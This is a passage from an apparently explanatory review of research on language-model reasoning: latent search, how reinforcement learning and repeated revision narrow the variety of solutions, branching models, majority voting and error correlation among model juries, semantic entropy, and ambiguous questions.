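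They prove that a sequence of vectors can carry out a breadth-first search in this way, with one vector per level. The proof doesn't guarantee that training will find such vectors, so they tested the method on two search tasks. In the first, the model must find the smallest non-negative total that a list of numbers can give when each is either added or subtracted. For 5, 3 and 1, the answer is 5 − 3 − 1 = 1. In the second, the model must decide whether five cards, combined from left to right by addition, subtraction or multiplication, can make 24.

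| Method | Smallest total | Can the cards make 24? |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 68.4% | 74.4% |
| Written chain | 84.6% | 84.3% |
| Coconut | 92.8% | 78.6% |
| MUX | 99.6% | 88.7% |

MUX had only as many hidden steps as the search had levels, too few to list every possibility one at a time. Parallel search could plausibly explain its high accuracy, but the shortcuts on ProsQA showed that accuracy alone can't establish this. The card task also has at most 81 sequences of operations, and a model answering directly was right about three-quarters of the time. On GSM8K with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, MUX scored 68.1%, below the 71.7% for written chains.

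### What hidden search means for reliability

A search in hidden states produces no written steps for an evaluator to score, so the evaluator can't reject a bad branch before the answer appears. A program can still check the final answer if the task allows it. Users also can't see which alternatives the model explored or why it dropped them. Written reasoning is an imperfect record, since a model may settle on an answer before its text shows it, but a reader can check the written steps for errors.

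Translating hidden steps back into words doesn't solve this. In one of Deng and colleagues' examples, the correct calculation is 16 − 3 − 4 = 9 and 9 × 2 = 18. The most likely tokens at the hidden steps were "47 <<000=>>9218 <<18", followed by the correct answer. A reader might recognise 9, 2 and 18 in that string, but Aswal and colleagues showed that readable content in a hidden state need not affect the answer. An auditor would have to change the hidden states and see whether the answer changes.

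The benchmarks behind these results are mathematics problems and invented logic and search puzzles, so the scores measure accuracy rather than truthfulness. ProsQA, for instance, contains no facts about the world and no misleading suggestions. A test of truthfulness would need to use questions with false premises or deceptive images, and to compare hidden with written reasoning in models otherwise trained the same way.

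## Generating alternatives that differ from one another

Comparing ten written attempts is little more useful than reading one if they all take the same approach. If only one method works for a problem, a model that picks it 30% of the time has about a 97% chance of using it at least once in ten independent attempts, while a model that picks it 1% of the time has only about a 10% chance. Training often pushes models towards the second case, and repeatedly revising an answer can have a similar effect.

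### How reinforcement learning narrows the range

Reasoning models are trained largely by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models on mathematics, programming and visual mathematics before and after this training.

The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the untrained models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, an untrained model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version did. The visual tests, with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, showed the same pattern.

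An invented example with two problems shows how this can happen:

| | One attempt, before training | One attempt, after | 128 attempts, before | 128 attempts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem A | 10% | 60% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Problem B | 2% | 0% | 92% | 0% |
| Average | 6% | 30% | 96% | 50% |

Training makes the model much better at A and removes its small chance of solving B. Yue and colleagues found this pattern on Minerva, where training increased both the number of problems the model solved on almost every attempt and the number it never solved. In one training run, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

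Lucky guesses don't explain the untrained models' coverage. Yue and colleagues read the solutions to 25 GSM8K questions that an untrained model rarely got right, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of the questions. When they raised the trained model's *temperature*, the setting that controls randomness, until its output was as varied as the untrained model's, its coverage improved slightly but remained below the untrained model's.

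Training on a stronger model's solutions had the opposite effect. A 7-billion-parameter model had higher coverage at every number of attempts after training on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning also often raised coverage, for both small and large numbers of attempts, when a curriculum controlled which problems the model trained on at each stage.

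### How repeated revision gets stuck

Rance, Pizzati and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling*, found that a model revising its answer often settles into an *attractor*, a set of answers it rarely leaves, so revision may not get it away from a bad first idea. They count a set as an attractor if the chance of leaving it at the next step is below 10% and some nearby answers lead into it more than 90% of the time.

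The researchers tested three methods. In the first, the model criticises its latest answer and revises it. In the second, it summarises the answer and tries again with the summary. In the third, it keeps 12 answers at a time and writes each new one after reading three from the previous round. The researchers ran each method with three models on two sets of olympiad-style mathematics problems and one set of games, for a total of 27 combinations.

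To detect attractors, Rance and colleagues had a small model summarise every answer in four sentences, naming the theorems used. They then grouped similar summaries and counted how often the process moved from one group to another. On average, 53.8% of runs had entered an attractor by the fourth round (range 23% to 89%).

An attractor is harmless if its answers are right. In one problem, the task was to find the smallest n such that any n diagonals of a convex 1,001-sided polygon are together at least as long as all the others. One run gave the correct answer, 499,000, at the start and kept it. Another made errors in its first three answers, then repeated the same false argument from the fourth on.

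In 15.4% of cases where two runs on the same problem both ended in attractors, one run had settled on only wrong answers and the other had not. Rance and colleagues calculate from this that escaping bad attractors could raise accuracy by at least 5.8 percentage points. The 5.8-point figure is a minimum because it includes only problems on which another run found a right answer.

### Switching between models

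To keep runs out of attractors, Rance and colleagues choose a model at random for each call, since an answer that traps one model may not trap another. They mixed GPT-OSS-120B with two weaker models, Gemma 3 12B and Granite 4.1 8B. The share of runs in an attractor by the fourth round fell from 53.0% with GPT-OSS-120B alone to 31.8% with the mix.

In one case, GPT-OSS-120B kept answering 17,424 because its otherwise correct derivation included some even numbers that it should have excluded. Gemma, the weaker model, did not solve the problem either and often answered 132. It made more errors but took a different approach. Its attempt still helped GPT-OSS-120B, which detected the inconsistency when it had to combine the two, changed its answer to 263, and then reached the correct answer, 69,169.

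The table shows coverage with 60 attempts per problem, averaged over the three sets of problems and, for revision, over the three methods.

| How the attempts were made | GPT-OSS-120B alone | Mixture of three models |
|---|---|---|
| Separately | 75.4% | 74.0% |
| By revision | 75.0% | 77.3% |

Mixing models helped only when attempts built on one another. Rance and colleagues report that revision with the mixture beat separate attempts from the same mixture by 3.3 points. The advantage over separate attempts from the strongest model alone is about 1.9 points. However, mixing lowered coverage from 80.7% to 77.3% when models criticised and revised their answers to the games.

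Switching models can also lead the process away from a right answer, so GPT-OSS-120B alone had better final accuracy than a fixed mixture with the 12-answer method. Rance and colleagues improved on GPT-OSS-120B alone by using it for 83% of calls at the start and gradually raising its share to 100%. This increased accuracy by 2.2 points on the larger mathematics set and 2.3 points on the games.

Mixing models improved coverage least when the models came from the same family or had similar ability. Different models can also share errors, and switching between them would not remove those. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of grid puzzles, attractors were less common to begin with, and mixing made little difference.

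Two simpler changes, rewording the problem at each call and raising the temperature, brought no clear improvement for GPT-OSS-120B. Rewording may be more useful for separate attempts. In *Is Depth All You Need?* (2025), combining reworded prompts with repeated sampling and a vote gave the highest average accuracy of the breadth methods tested, 85.1% over ten datasets.

### Models trained to branch

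Developers can also train a model to open several lines of reasoning within one response. In *Parallel-R1*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note that Google attributed Gemini's success at the International Mathematical Olympiad partly to this parallel thinking. That result doesn't show how much parallel thinking contributed, or whether Gemini's lines of reasoning differed from one another.

Wen, Su and colleagues (2025), in *ParaThinker*, trained models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters to branch at the start of a response:

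1. The model opens each path with a different learned marker, which is meant to steer it in a different direction.
2. All paths run at the same time, and each can see only the question and its own text.
3. When one path finishes, the others stop too. The model then reads all of them and writes a single answer.

The training data contained about 6,200 problems, each with six solutions, many written by stronger models. Each solution received a randomly chosen marker, so the model could later start eight paths even though it had never seen more than six together. The table shows average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks.

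| Method | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| One chain, best length tested | 50.9% | 69.5% |
| Majority vote over eight separate chains | 60.4% | 76.4% |
| ParaThinker with eight paths | 63.2% | 77.0% |

ParaThinker beat a single chain by 12.3 and 7.5 points, but it beat a simple vote over eight chains from the original models by only 2.8 and 0.6 points. These results don't establish that the markers made the paths more varied, since reading the paths in full may be a better way to combine them than counting answers. Running the paths together added only about 7% to the response time, because most of that time is spent moving data in memory and the paths share much of this work.

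Parallel-R1 instead lets the model decide when to branch. At a difficult step, it can pause, write two or more paths, summarise them and continue. Examples of this kind of reasoning are hard to obtain. A capable model produced correctly formatted branching solutions for 83.7% of easy GSM8K problems but for none of the harder problems used later in training. Zheng and colleagues therefore taught a 4-billion-parameter model the format on the easy problems, then used reinforcement learning to teach it to solve harder ones.

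The best version averaged 48.9% on four mathematics benchmarks, compared with 45.1% for ordinary reinforcement learning. (The 8.4% improvement in the paper's abstract is this 3.8-point gain expressed relative to the baseline.)

Training the model to branch without losing accuracy was difficult. In a version that generated each path without access to the others, the model branched in 13.6% of responses when only correct answers were rewarded. Rewarding branching directly raised this to 80.3%, but accuracy on AMC 2023, a school competition, fell from 69.7% to 59.4%. Alternating the two rewards produced branching in 63.0% of responses and 67.5% accuracy.

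As training continued, branches also appeared later in the response, which Zheng and colleagues interpret as a shift from exploring possible solutions to checking an answer the model has already found. In another experiment, they rewarded branching for the first 200 training steps and only accuracy after that. Branching became less common, yet accuracy on AIME 2025 peaked at 25.6%, higher than with ordinary reinforcement learning. Branching may therefore help a model learn even if it later branches less, although a peak on a test with 30 problems is weak evidence.

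### When branches become paraphrases

Qian, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Thinking for Large Language Model with Path Diversity*, reproduced Parallel-R1 and used GPT-5-mini to rate the similarity of 1,156 pairs of paths. It gave 61.81% of the pairs a score of at least 0.9 out of 1.

In one problem, the model had to count the complex numbers z that satisfy z⁵ = z̄, where z̄ is the conjugate of z. Before branching, it made an algebra mistake and got 7θ = 2πk instead of 6θ = 2πk, where θ is the angle of z and k is a whole number. It counted eight solutions instead of seven. It then opened two paths, and both repeated the wrong count.

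Qian and colleagues blame the reward, which depends only on the final answer. The same model writes every path, so training reinforces its most reliable approach in all of them. This argument is plausible but not a proof, because varied paths would also earn more reward if they led to more correct answers. Qian and colleagues acknowledge in the appendix that their argument doesn't show that the paths must converge on one approach.

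Their remedy, DPT, adds a small reward for paths that begin differently:

reward = correctness + 0.2 × format + 0.1 × share of path pairs with different first tokens

The rewards for correctness and format are each either 1 or 0. The two extra rewards apply in only two of every ten training steps, so that training doesn't favor variety over correctness. The table shows coverage on AIME 2025.

| Training | 1 attempt | 16 attempts | 256 attempts |
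|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 16.0% | 33.3% | 56.0% |
| Parallel-R1 | 18.3% | 38.5% | 50.9% |
| DPT | 18.5% | 40.2% | 57.0% |

Parallel-R1 scores higher than ordinary training with few attempts but lower at 256, so teaching a model to branch can narrow the range of problems it can solve. DPT restores the lost coverage, but it finishes only one percentage point above ordinary training, which is less than one problem out of 30.

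Across all the mathematics tests, DPT raised the average score from 49.3% to 51.3%. (The paper gives two figures for one of the results in that average, 43.3% and 40.2%. The lower one would reduce the gain to about 1.5 points.)

Qian and colleagues admit that a different first word doesn't guarantee a different method. In their successful example, DPT solves the same complex-number problem and opens two paths to find the possible values of r, the size of z. One path factorises r⁵ = r, and the other adds a geometric remark but uses the same equation. The model works out the angles correctly after the branches have ended, so branching wasn't the reason it avoided the earlier mistake.

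### Planning the approaches first

Another way to make the paths differ is to choose the approaches before working any of them out. In *OPE*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-8B list four short outlines in one response and then write one solution for each. Unlike independent samples, each new outline is conditioned on the earlier ones. Hou and Tang's randomised search order also varies the starting point, but it only works on problems whose parts can be reordered.

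Training alternated between writing outlines and following them. The comparison model, trained for the same number of steps, wrote four independent solutions. The table shows averages over six mathematics benchmarks.

| Measure | Independent solutions | Outlines first |
|---|---|---|
| One solution, chosen at random | 35.5% | 38.5% |
| Majority vote over four | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| At least one of four correct | 47.2% | 50.6% |

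Coverage rose by 3.4 points, but single-solution accuracy rose by 2.9, so much of the improvement may come from better solutions instead of more varied ones. The AIME 2025 results are clearer evidence of variety, because single-solution accuracy fell slightly, from 22.0% to 21.5%, while coverage rose from 32.3% to 34.7%.

The reward for outlines was the average success rate of the solutions written from them. This reward doesn't favour variety, since four copies of the most reliable outline would score at least as well as that outline combined with three weaker ones. The variety has to come from the initial examples and from listing the outlines together. Before reinforcement learning, outlining had lower coverage than independent solutions (39.0% compared with 42.3%), so asking an untrained model for outlines may not help.

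The next table compares the gains from the three remedies in percentage points.

| Remedy | Compared with | Coverage | Accuracy of the answer delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching models during revision | Revision with the strongest model alone | about +2, 60 attempts | +2.2 and +2.3, when weaker models were phased out |
| Rewarding different openings | Parallel-R1 | +6.1, 256 attempts on AIME 2025 | +0.2, one response on AIME 2025 |
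| Writing outlines first | Independent solutions | +3.4, four solutions | +3.9, majority vote |

The studies used different models and problems, so these figures don't show which remedy works best. Switching models is the easiest to try because, unlike the other two, it needs no training, but it is useful mainly when the model revises earlier answers. The best choice also depends on how varied a model's attempts already are, as Choraria and colleagues found when they compared separate attempts with refinement.

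### Checking that attempts really differ

Wording is a poor measure of variety. Qian and colleagues report *Jaccard distance*, the fraction of the distinct words in two texts that appear in only one of them. DPT raised it from 0.53–0.58 to 0.89–0.93. But "halve 18 to get 9" and "nine is what remains after dividing eighteen by two" share no words, so their distance is 1 even though they describe the same calculation.

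Distinct final answers are easy to count, and paraphrasing is less likely to inflate the count. Guo and colleagues found an average of 27.6 distinct answers per question in 256 solutions with outlines, compared with 23.5 without. A plain count can mislead, however, because an answer that appears once adds as much as a common one. Hou and Tang's variety formula corrects for this. Without the division by the number of solutions, it is 1 / Σq², where q is the share of solutions that give each answer. If 20 attempts give four answers five times each, the result is 4. If one answer appears 17 times and three others appear once each, it is about 1.4.

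The number of different answers a model produces is not a reliable measure of how varied its methods are. A model that uses one method throughout but makes random arithmetic errors will produce many different answers, while two different methods may lead to the same answer. Measuring variety therefore also requires comparing the methods.

Rance and colleagues' summaries offer a practical way to do this. A model reduces each attempt to a few sentences that name the main theorem or construction, and a program groups similar summaries. A person should read a sample from each group, because a model may treat a change of notation as a new method or overlook a real difference.

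The last check is whether the variety helps. On problems with known answers, the user can compare coverage and single-attempt accuracy before and after a change, keeping the number of attempts the same. If coverage rises while single-attempt accuracy stays the same, the attempts are succeeding on a wider range of problems. If the number of distinct answers rises but coverage doesn't, the model is probably only producing a wider variety of wrong answers.

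## Choosing among the alternatives, and what agreement proves

When people have no evaluator or program to check complete answers, they often choose among them by majority vote. They are then taking agreement as evidence of truth, which is sound only if the wrong answers don't also agree with each other.

### What a vote amplifies

Suppose a model answers a question correctly 45% of the time. If its errors divide evenly among eleven wrong answers, each comes up 5% of the time, and a vote over 20 samples picks the right answer about 99% of the time. If the model instead gives the same wrong answer 50% of the time, a vote over 100 samples picks the right answer only about 30% of the time, and a vote over 1,000 samples only about 5%. Voting therefore amplifies whatever answer the model gives most often, including a common misconception.

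*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) tested voting on the 198 graduate-level science questions of GPQA Diamond. Voting over 64 samples lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because the gains were rarer but larger than the losses. For example, suppose a model answers three questions correctly 20%, 20% and 50% of the time, and the right answer is the most common one only on the third. A single sample averages 30% accuracy. A large vote gets the first two wrong and the third right, which averages 33%.

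Voting was unreliable even on the questions with the most agreement, where Qwen's most common answer was right 52.5% of the time and Llama's 28.6%.

These are small chat models. To find out what reasoning changes, Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran two sizes of Qwen3 with their thinking mode on and off, keeping the weights the same. The study measures how often two wrong answers to the same question coincide:

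C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

Here n is the number of wrong answers and nₐ is the number of times a particular wrong answer appears. If a model gives five wrong answers and four are identical, C is 12/20, or 0.6. Reasoning raised C in all ten comparisons, for example from 0.38 to 0.51 for the smaller model on MATH-500.

More concentrated errors should make voting less useful, but reasoning also reduced the share of questions on which fewer than half the samples were correct, from 36.9% to 13.6% on average. The two effects roughly cancelled on MATH-500, where voting over eight samples removed about a quarter of the errors of a single sample for both reasoning and non-reasoning models.

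Giving confident answers more weight didn't help. Althoubi tested 280 combinations of weighting method, model and benchmark, and none beat a plain majority vote after a correction for the number of tests. The weighted vote chose a different answer in only 1.5% of cases.

### How many independent votes a panel contains

If repeated samples share a model's errors, votes from different models might do better. Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785, describes the ideal case, in which voters are independent and each is right more than half the time on a yes-or-no question. The majority then becomes almost certain to be right as voters are added.

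Different models are not fully independent. Their *error correlation*, r, is 0 if one model's errors are unrelated to another's and 1 if they always fail on the same questions. If the error of a single voter has variance v, the average error of n voters has variance

(v / n) × (1 + (n − 1)r)

For independent voters, it would be v / n. A correlated panel therefore averages out only as much error as this number of independent voters:

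n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

However many voters join, this number cannot exceed 1/r.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, applied the formula to models that judge which of two responses is better. They made ten judges by giving each of five small open-weight models two prompts, one asking for a direct choice and the other asking the model to rate the responses before comparing them. On 1,133 pairs with known correct choices, the average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.21, so the ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones.

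Ignoring the correlation between votes can make a difference between two systems look more certain than it is. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 pairs and tested whether the judges significantly preferred one side. In one category of questions, 28% of the draws gave a significant result only if the test treated every vote as independent. The same happened in 22% of the draws for factuality questions and at most 2% for mathematics questions.

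In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) found a higher correlation among nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

| Panel | Error correlation | Judges | Effective number | Limit for a larger panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues, small open models | 0.21 | 10 | 3.5 | 4.8 |
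| Hossain and colleagues, leading models | 0.56 | 3 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Kohli, seven families | 0.39 | 9 | 2.2 | 2.6 |

When Kohli's nine judges were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. Some of the nine judges' wrong answers may be defensible, because the correct label was the one that most of 100 human annotators chose. Weighting the judges by accuracy or estimating their error patterns closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and an independent one, even with access to the correct labels.

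The effective number measures lost information and does not predict a vote's accuracy. The majority vote of the table's leading models (GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) was right on 93.3% of 400 pairs. Hossain and colleagues then added three Gemini models and five small open ones, whose votes were more independent but often less accurate. The effective number rose from 1.4 to 3.8, but the majority's accuracy fell to 91.5%.

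### When a jury of different models helps

In *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026), Qwen3-235B writes 12 candidate solutions to a problem. Four models from different companies each solve the same problem once, without seeing one another's work, and their most common answer determines which candidate to return. The last column of the table shows how often at least one of the 12 candidates was right.

| Benchmark | Self-consistency | Cross-model jury | Any candidate right |
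|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 36.7% | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| OlympiadBench | 65.4% | 72.6% | 79.1% |
| MATH-500 | 95.2% | 96.6% | 98.6% |
| GPQA Diamond | 33.3% | 35.9% | 53.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | 43.8% | 46.2% | 48.9% |

When Qwen3-235B scored its own candidates instead, it chose a correct one on 30.0% of the AIME 2024 problems, fewer than the plain vote did. The jury also did about as well as the best of four trained verifiers on MATH-500 and better than all four on GPQA.

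The 20-point gain on AIME 2024 is six problems out of 30, and the gain on GPQA was too small to distinguish from chance. Part of the improvement may come from adding models that are better at these problems. The jury was right 70% of the time on AIME 2024 when it answered directly instead of choosing from Qwen's candidates. Liu also compared panels of equal size and accuracy, and attributes the advantage to errors that differ between models.

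A much larger panel did worse than its best member on Colombian law. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. A majority vote scored 84.3%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro alone scored 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

The two results conflict less than they seem, because the studies compared their panels with different baselines. Liu used repeated samples from one model, while Manrique and colleagues used the best model on the panel. The 15 models averaged 74.6% on the law questions, about 10 points below the vote, so a vote is useful to someone who doesn't know which model is best. But someone with even a few questions whose answers are known can use them to find a strong model, and may be better off using it alone.

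At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the law questions, but 15 models guessing at random among four options would include a right answer on 98.7% of them. The result is therefore weak evidence for Manrique and colleagues' inference that the group "knows" the answers.

What matters for a vote is whether models give the same wrong answer, as well as whether they fail together. Liu models this with four quantities: the number of models M, their average accuracy a, their error correlation r, and the chance s that a wrong model gives the most attractive wrong answer. With k = 1/r − 1, the chance that all M models agree on that wrong answer is

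s^M × Π ((1 − a)k + j) / (k + j), multiplied over j = 0 to M − 1

For four models with 60% accuracy and an error correlation of 0.5, the product is 0.19. If s is 0.5, all four agree on the wrong answer to 1.2% of questions. With the same accuracy and error correlation but an s of 0.9, they do so on 12.5%. In Liu's experiments, such unanimous errors never occurred on AIME, where many wrong numbers are possible, but they occurred on 3.0% of GPQA questions and 14.3% of MMLU-Pro questions, which have up to ten options.

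Choosing models from different companies reduces the problem only slightly. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had 15 open-weight models judge whether claims were true. If two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, they both accept the same false claim at the rate

p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If both models have a 20% error rate, lowering their error correlation, r, from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share of false claims that both accept from 9.8% to 8.2%. Keeping r at 0.36 but lowering both error rates to 15% reduces it to 6.8%. In the experiments, pairing models from different families lowered r from 0.36 to 0.26 when small classifiers read the models' verdicts from their internal activations. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, it rose slightly,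 from 8.4% to 8.9%.

No vote can succeed on a question that every model gets wrong. If β is the share of such questions, as in Chen's *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), then any method that returns one of the models' answers has an accuracy of at most 1 − β. Pairwise correlations between the models' errors don't determine β. For example, if three models each fail on half of all questions and the correlation between any two models' errors is zero, all three could fail together on a quarter of the questions or on none.

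Chen found that all 67 models tested failed on the same 5.2% of MATH-500 problems, more than twice the share predicted by a statistical model based on pairwise correlations. This estimate rests on 17 problems. Even when at least one model answers a question correctly, it is hard to tell which model to trust. On a mixture of easier benchmarks, perfectly choosing among 15 models for each question would have scored 4.4 points more than the best model alone, but the best of four automatic selectors achieved only 9% of that gain.

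### Questions of fact and forecasts

Voting has had many of its successes in mathematics, where wrong answers can differ from one another. In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) tested voting on yes-or-no questions about facts, common sense, expert knowledge and future events. They drew 25 samples from each of five open-weight models and combined them with five rules, including a majority vote and votes weighted by confidence. No rule consistently beat a single sample, and none did better than chance on the forecasting questions.

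One of the rules, *Surprisingly Popular*, is meant for cases where the majority is wrong. Each model also predicts how the others will vote, and the rule picks the answer that gets more votes than predicted. If 60% vote yes but the models predicted 75%, the rule picks no. This works if a well-informed minority knows the truth and also expects most others to get it wrong. Choosing the opposite of the rule's answer was right 80% of the time on the expert questions and about half the time on the other sets. The rule therefore can't identify the right answer unless we already know whether to follow it or reverse it.

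Some of the agreement between models comes from shared habits of answering rather than from facts they all learned in training. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also gave models random strings of 32 characters and asked them to choose A, B, C or D. There was no right answer, yet some pairs of models agreed well above chance, with a chance-corrected agreement of up to 0.35.

*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) reports a better result on forecasts. Fifteen models estimated the probabilities of events from a prediction market, and a simple statistical model used 160 questions with known outcomes to learn how much weight to give each model's estimates. On 94 later questions, whose answers none of the models could have seen in training, the weighted forecast was more accurate than every single model and every simple average. The weights were based on the outcomes of past events, which are outside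 evidence that a plain vote lacks. The language models were still substantially less accurate than the prediction market.

### Disagreement as a warning

Disagreement might be a sign of error even if agreement is weak evidence of truth, but some disagreement is normal even in a good panel. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculate that if 20 independent advisers are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right more than 99.999% of the time, but at least two advisers dissent on 61% of questions.

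The margin, meaning the difference in votes between the two sides, is more informative. If independent advisers each have probability p of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, the odds that the majority is right are p / (1 − p) raised to the power of the margin. If each adviser is right 70% of the time, an 8–6 vote gives odds of (7/3)², or a probability of 84.5%, the same as a 2–0 vote. The margin is weaker evidence when the advisers' errors are correlated.

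Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned disagreement among a model's own answers into a test for errors:

1. Draw ten answers to the same question.
2. Group answers that mean the same thing, using a language model to check whether each implies the other.
3. Compute the entropy −Σ p log p, where p is the share of answers in each group.

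Ten answers with the same meaning give an entropy of zero, and a seven-to-three split gives 0.61. Answers are grouped by meaning so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same answer. The measure is meant to detect *confabulations*, errors that change arbitrarily from one sample to the next. For example, a model asked which protein a cancer drug targets may name the right variant in some samples and a similar but wrong one in others.

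Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, a wrong answer had higher semantic entropy than a right one in 79% of random pairs, compared with 69% for entropy computed from wording. The models were from 2023. Farquhar and colleagues point out that semantic entropy doesn't help when a model is consistently wrong, a limit that applies to models of any age.

*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) measures that limit by studying errors that a model repeats in every sample. These errors stay as common or become more common as models get larger. According to Althoubi's summary, semantic entropy ranked an error above a right answer 88% of the time when the wrong answers varied, but only 46% of the time when they were all the same. Four types of error detector performed poorly on these repeated errors, though a classifier that also uses a second model did better.

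A system that abstains when its samples disagree can get a larger share of its answers right. Suppose a model is asked 100 questions. On 60 it is consistently right, on 10 it is consistently wrong, and on 30 its samples disagree and its chosen answer is right 10 times. If it answers everything, it is right 70% of the time. If it declines the 30 uncertain questions, it is right on 60 of 70, or 86%. But it also withholds 10 right answers, and more sampling would not reveal its 10 remaining errors.

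Questions with logically related answers can expose some of those errors. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of opposite claims, such as one number being larger than another and the same number being smaller. If two models both accept both claims, they share an error, which can be detected without knowing which claim is true. This check detected 30% to 78% of the shared errors in the models' written verdicts. It misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one.

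Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, tested Qwen3-30B on 995 factual questions that it had answered correctly in all 30 samples. Its accuracy fell to 33.8% when the prompt contained misleading context. They also tested whether models knew related facts. Under simulated pressure from other models, Qwen3's accuracy fell by 17.6 points on facts where it answered the related questions well and by 28.8 points where it answered them badly. Repeated agreement therefore does not show that an answer is robust, even when the answer is correct.

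### Where only an outside check helps

When a program can check answers, only one candidate has to be right, whereas a vote requires the right answer to be the most common. For many questions of fact, comparing a claim with a reliable document provides the same kind of check.

Most checks make mistakes, and their value depends on the model that supplies the candidates. Suppose a verifier accepts 95% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. If the model is right 20% of the time, 83% of the answers that pass are right. If the model is right only 5% of the time, that share falls to 50%. Drawing candidates until one passes doesn't change either figure. A different model may also make errors that the verifier misses more often, so *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) advises remeasuring a verifier's error rates whenever the model that writes the answers changes.

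Choosing among alternatives without such a check can make answers more accurate when the model gives the right answer more often than any other answer, or when different models make different mistakes. A user can't tell from the votes whether either condition holds, and has to test for it on similar questions with known answers. When models tend to make the same mistake, more votes only make the wrong answer look better supported.

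No selection method works if none of the candidates is right. Some of the hardest questions about Colombian law depended on a resolution that the prompt did not include or on a court ruling that was probably too recent for the models' training data. A model needs those documents to answer such questions reliably.

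## Handling ambiguous questions and false premises

A question can have several meanings, and a model that reasons flawlessly about one of them may still give the wrong answer for the person who asked. Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, use the example of a request to a film database: "Show horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget". The budget may apply to both genres or only to the thrillers. Suppose the database contains four films:

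| Film | Genre | Budget | If the budget applies to both genres | If it applies only to thrillers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Horror | 20M | Shown | Shown |
| B | Horror | 5M | Not shown | Shown |
| C | Thriller | 20M | Shown | Shown |
| D | Thriller | 60M | Not shown | Not shown |

A model that applies the budget condition to both genres can write a long chain of reasoning in which it finds the right tables, checks the units of the budget column and tests its query. Even if all these steps are correct, the results will leave out film B for a user who wanted every horror film. The checks can't catch this problem because they compare the query with the model's own reading of the request.

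A vote doesn't catch the ambiguity either. Suppose the model applies the budget to both genres 95% of the time, but half of the people who write this request want it applied only to the thrillers. A vote over 20 samples will almost certainly return films A and C, with about 95% agreement, and that answer will be wrong for half of the users. Even if the samples split, the split alone wouldn't show whether the model was unsure about the meaning of the request or about the facts.

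Saparina and Lapata tested whether sampling a model repeatedly produces different interpretations of an ambiguous question. They gave Qwen3 4B, a small model, 131 ambiguous database questions from the Ambrosia benchmark, with an average of 2.3 valid answers per question. One sample contained 21.2% of the valid answers, and ten samples together contained 24.2%. On clear questions, ten samples raised the share from 56.3% to 66.7%, so the samples did vary, but the model rarely changed how it interpreted an ambiguous request. On ambiguous questions about a text passage, the share rose more, from 35.0% to 43.8%, but ten samples still missed most of the valid answers.

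### Whether models notice

Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested whether models recognise ambiguity and whether they act on it. They drew 1,000 factual questions from the AmbigQA dataset, 575 of them ambiguous. "Who played Annie?", for instance, has a different answer for each film version. Ten models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answered the questions, and a judge model recorded whether each response contained an answer, a refusal or a clarifying question. In a separate test, the ten models judged whether each question was ambiguous. Su and Cardie ran both tests with and without relevant Wikipedia passages.

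When asked to judge whether questions were ambiguous, most models recognised 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. When asked to answer the questions, they typically did so more than 95% of the time, and even the models most likely to ask for clarification did so on only about 5% of ambiguous questions. Adding the passages raised average accuracy on ambiguous questions from 46% to 55% but made the models ask for clarification even less often.

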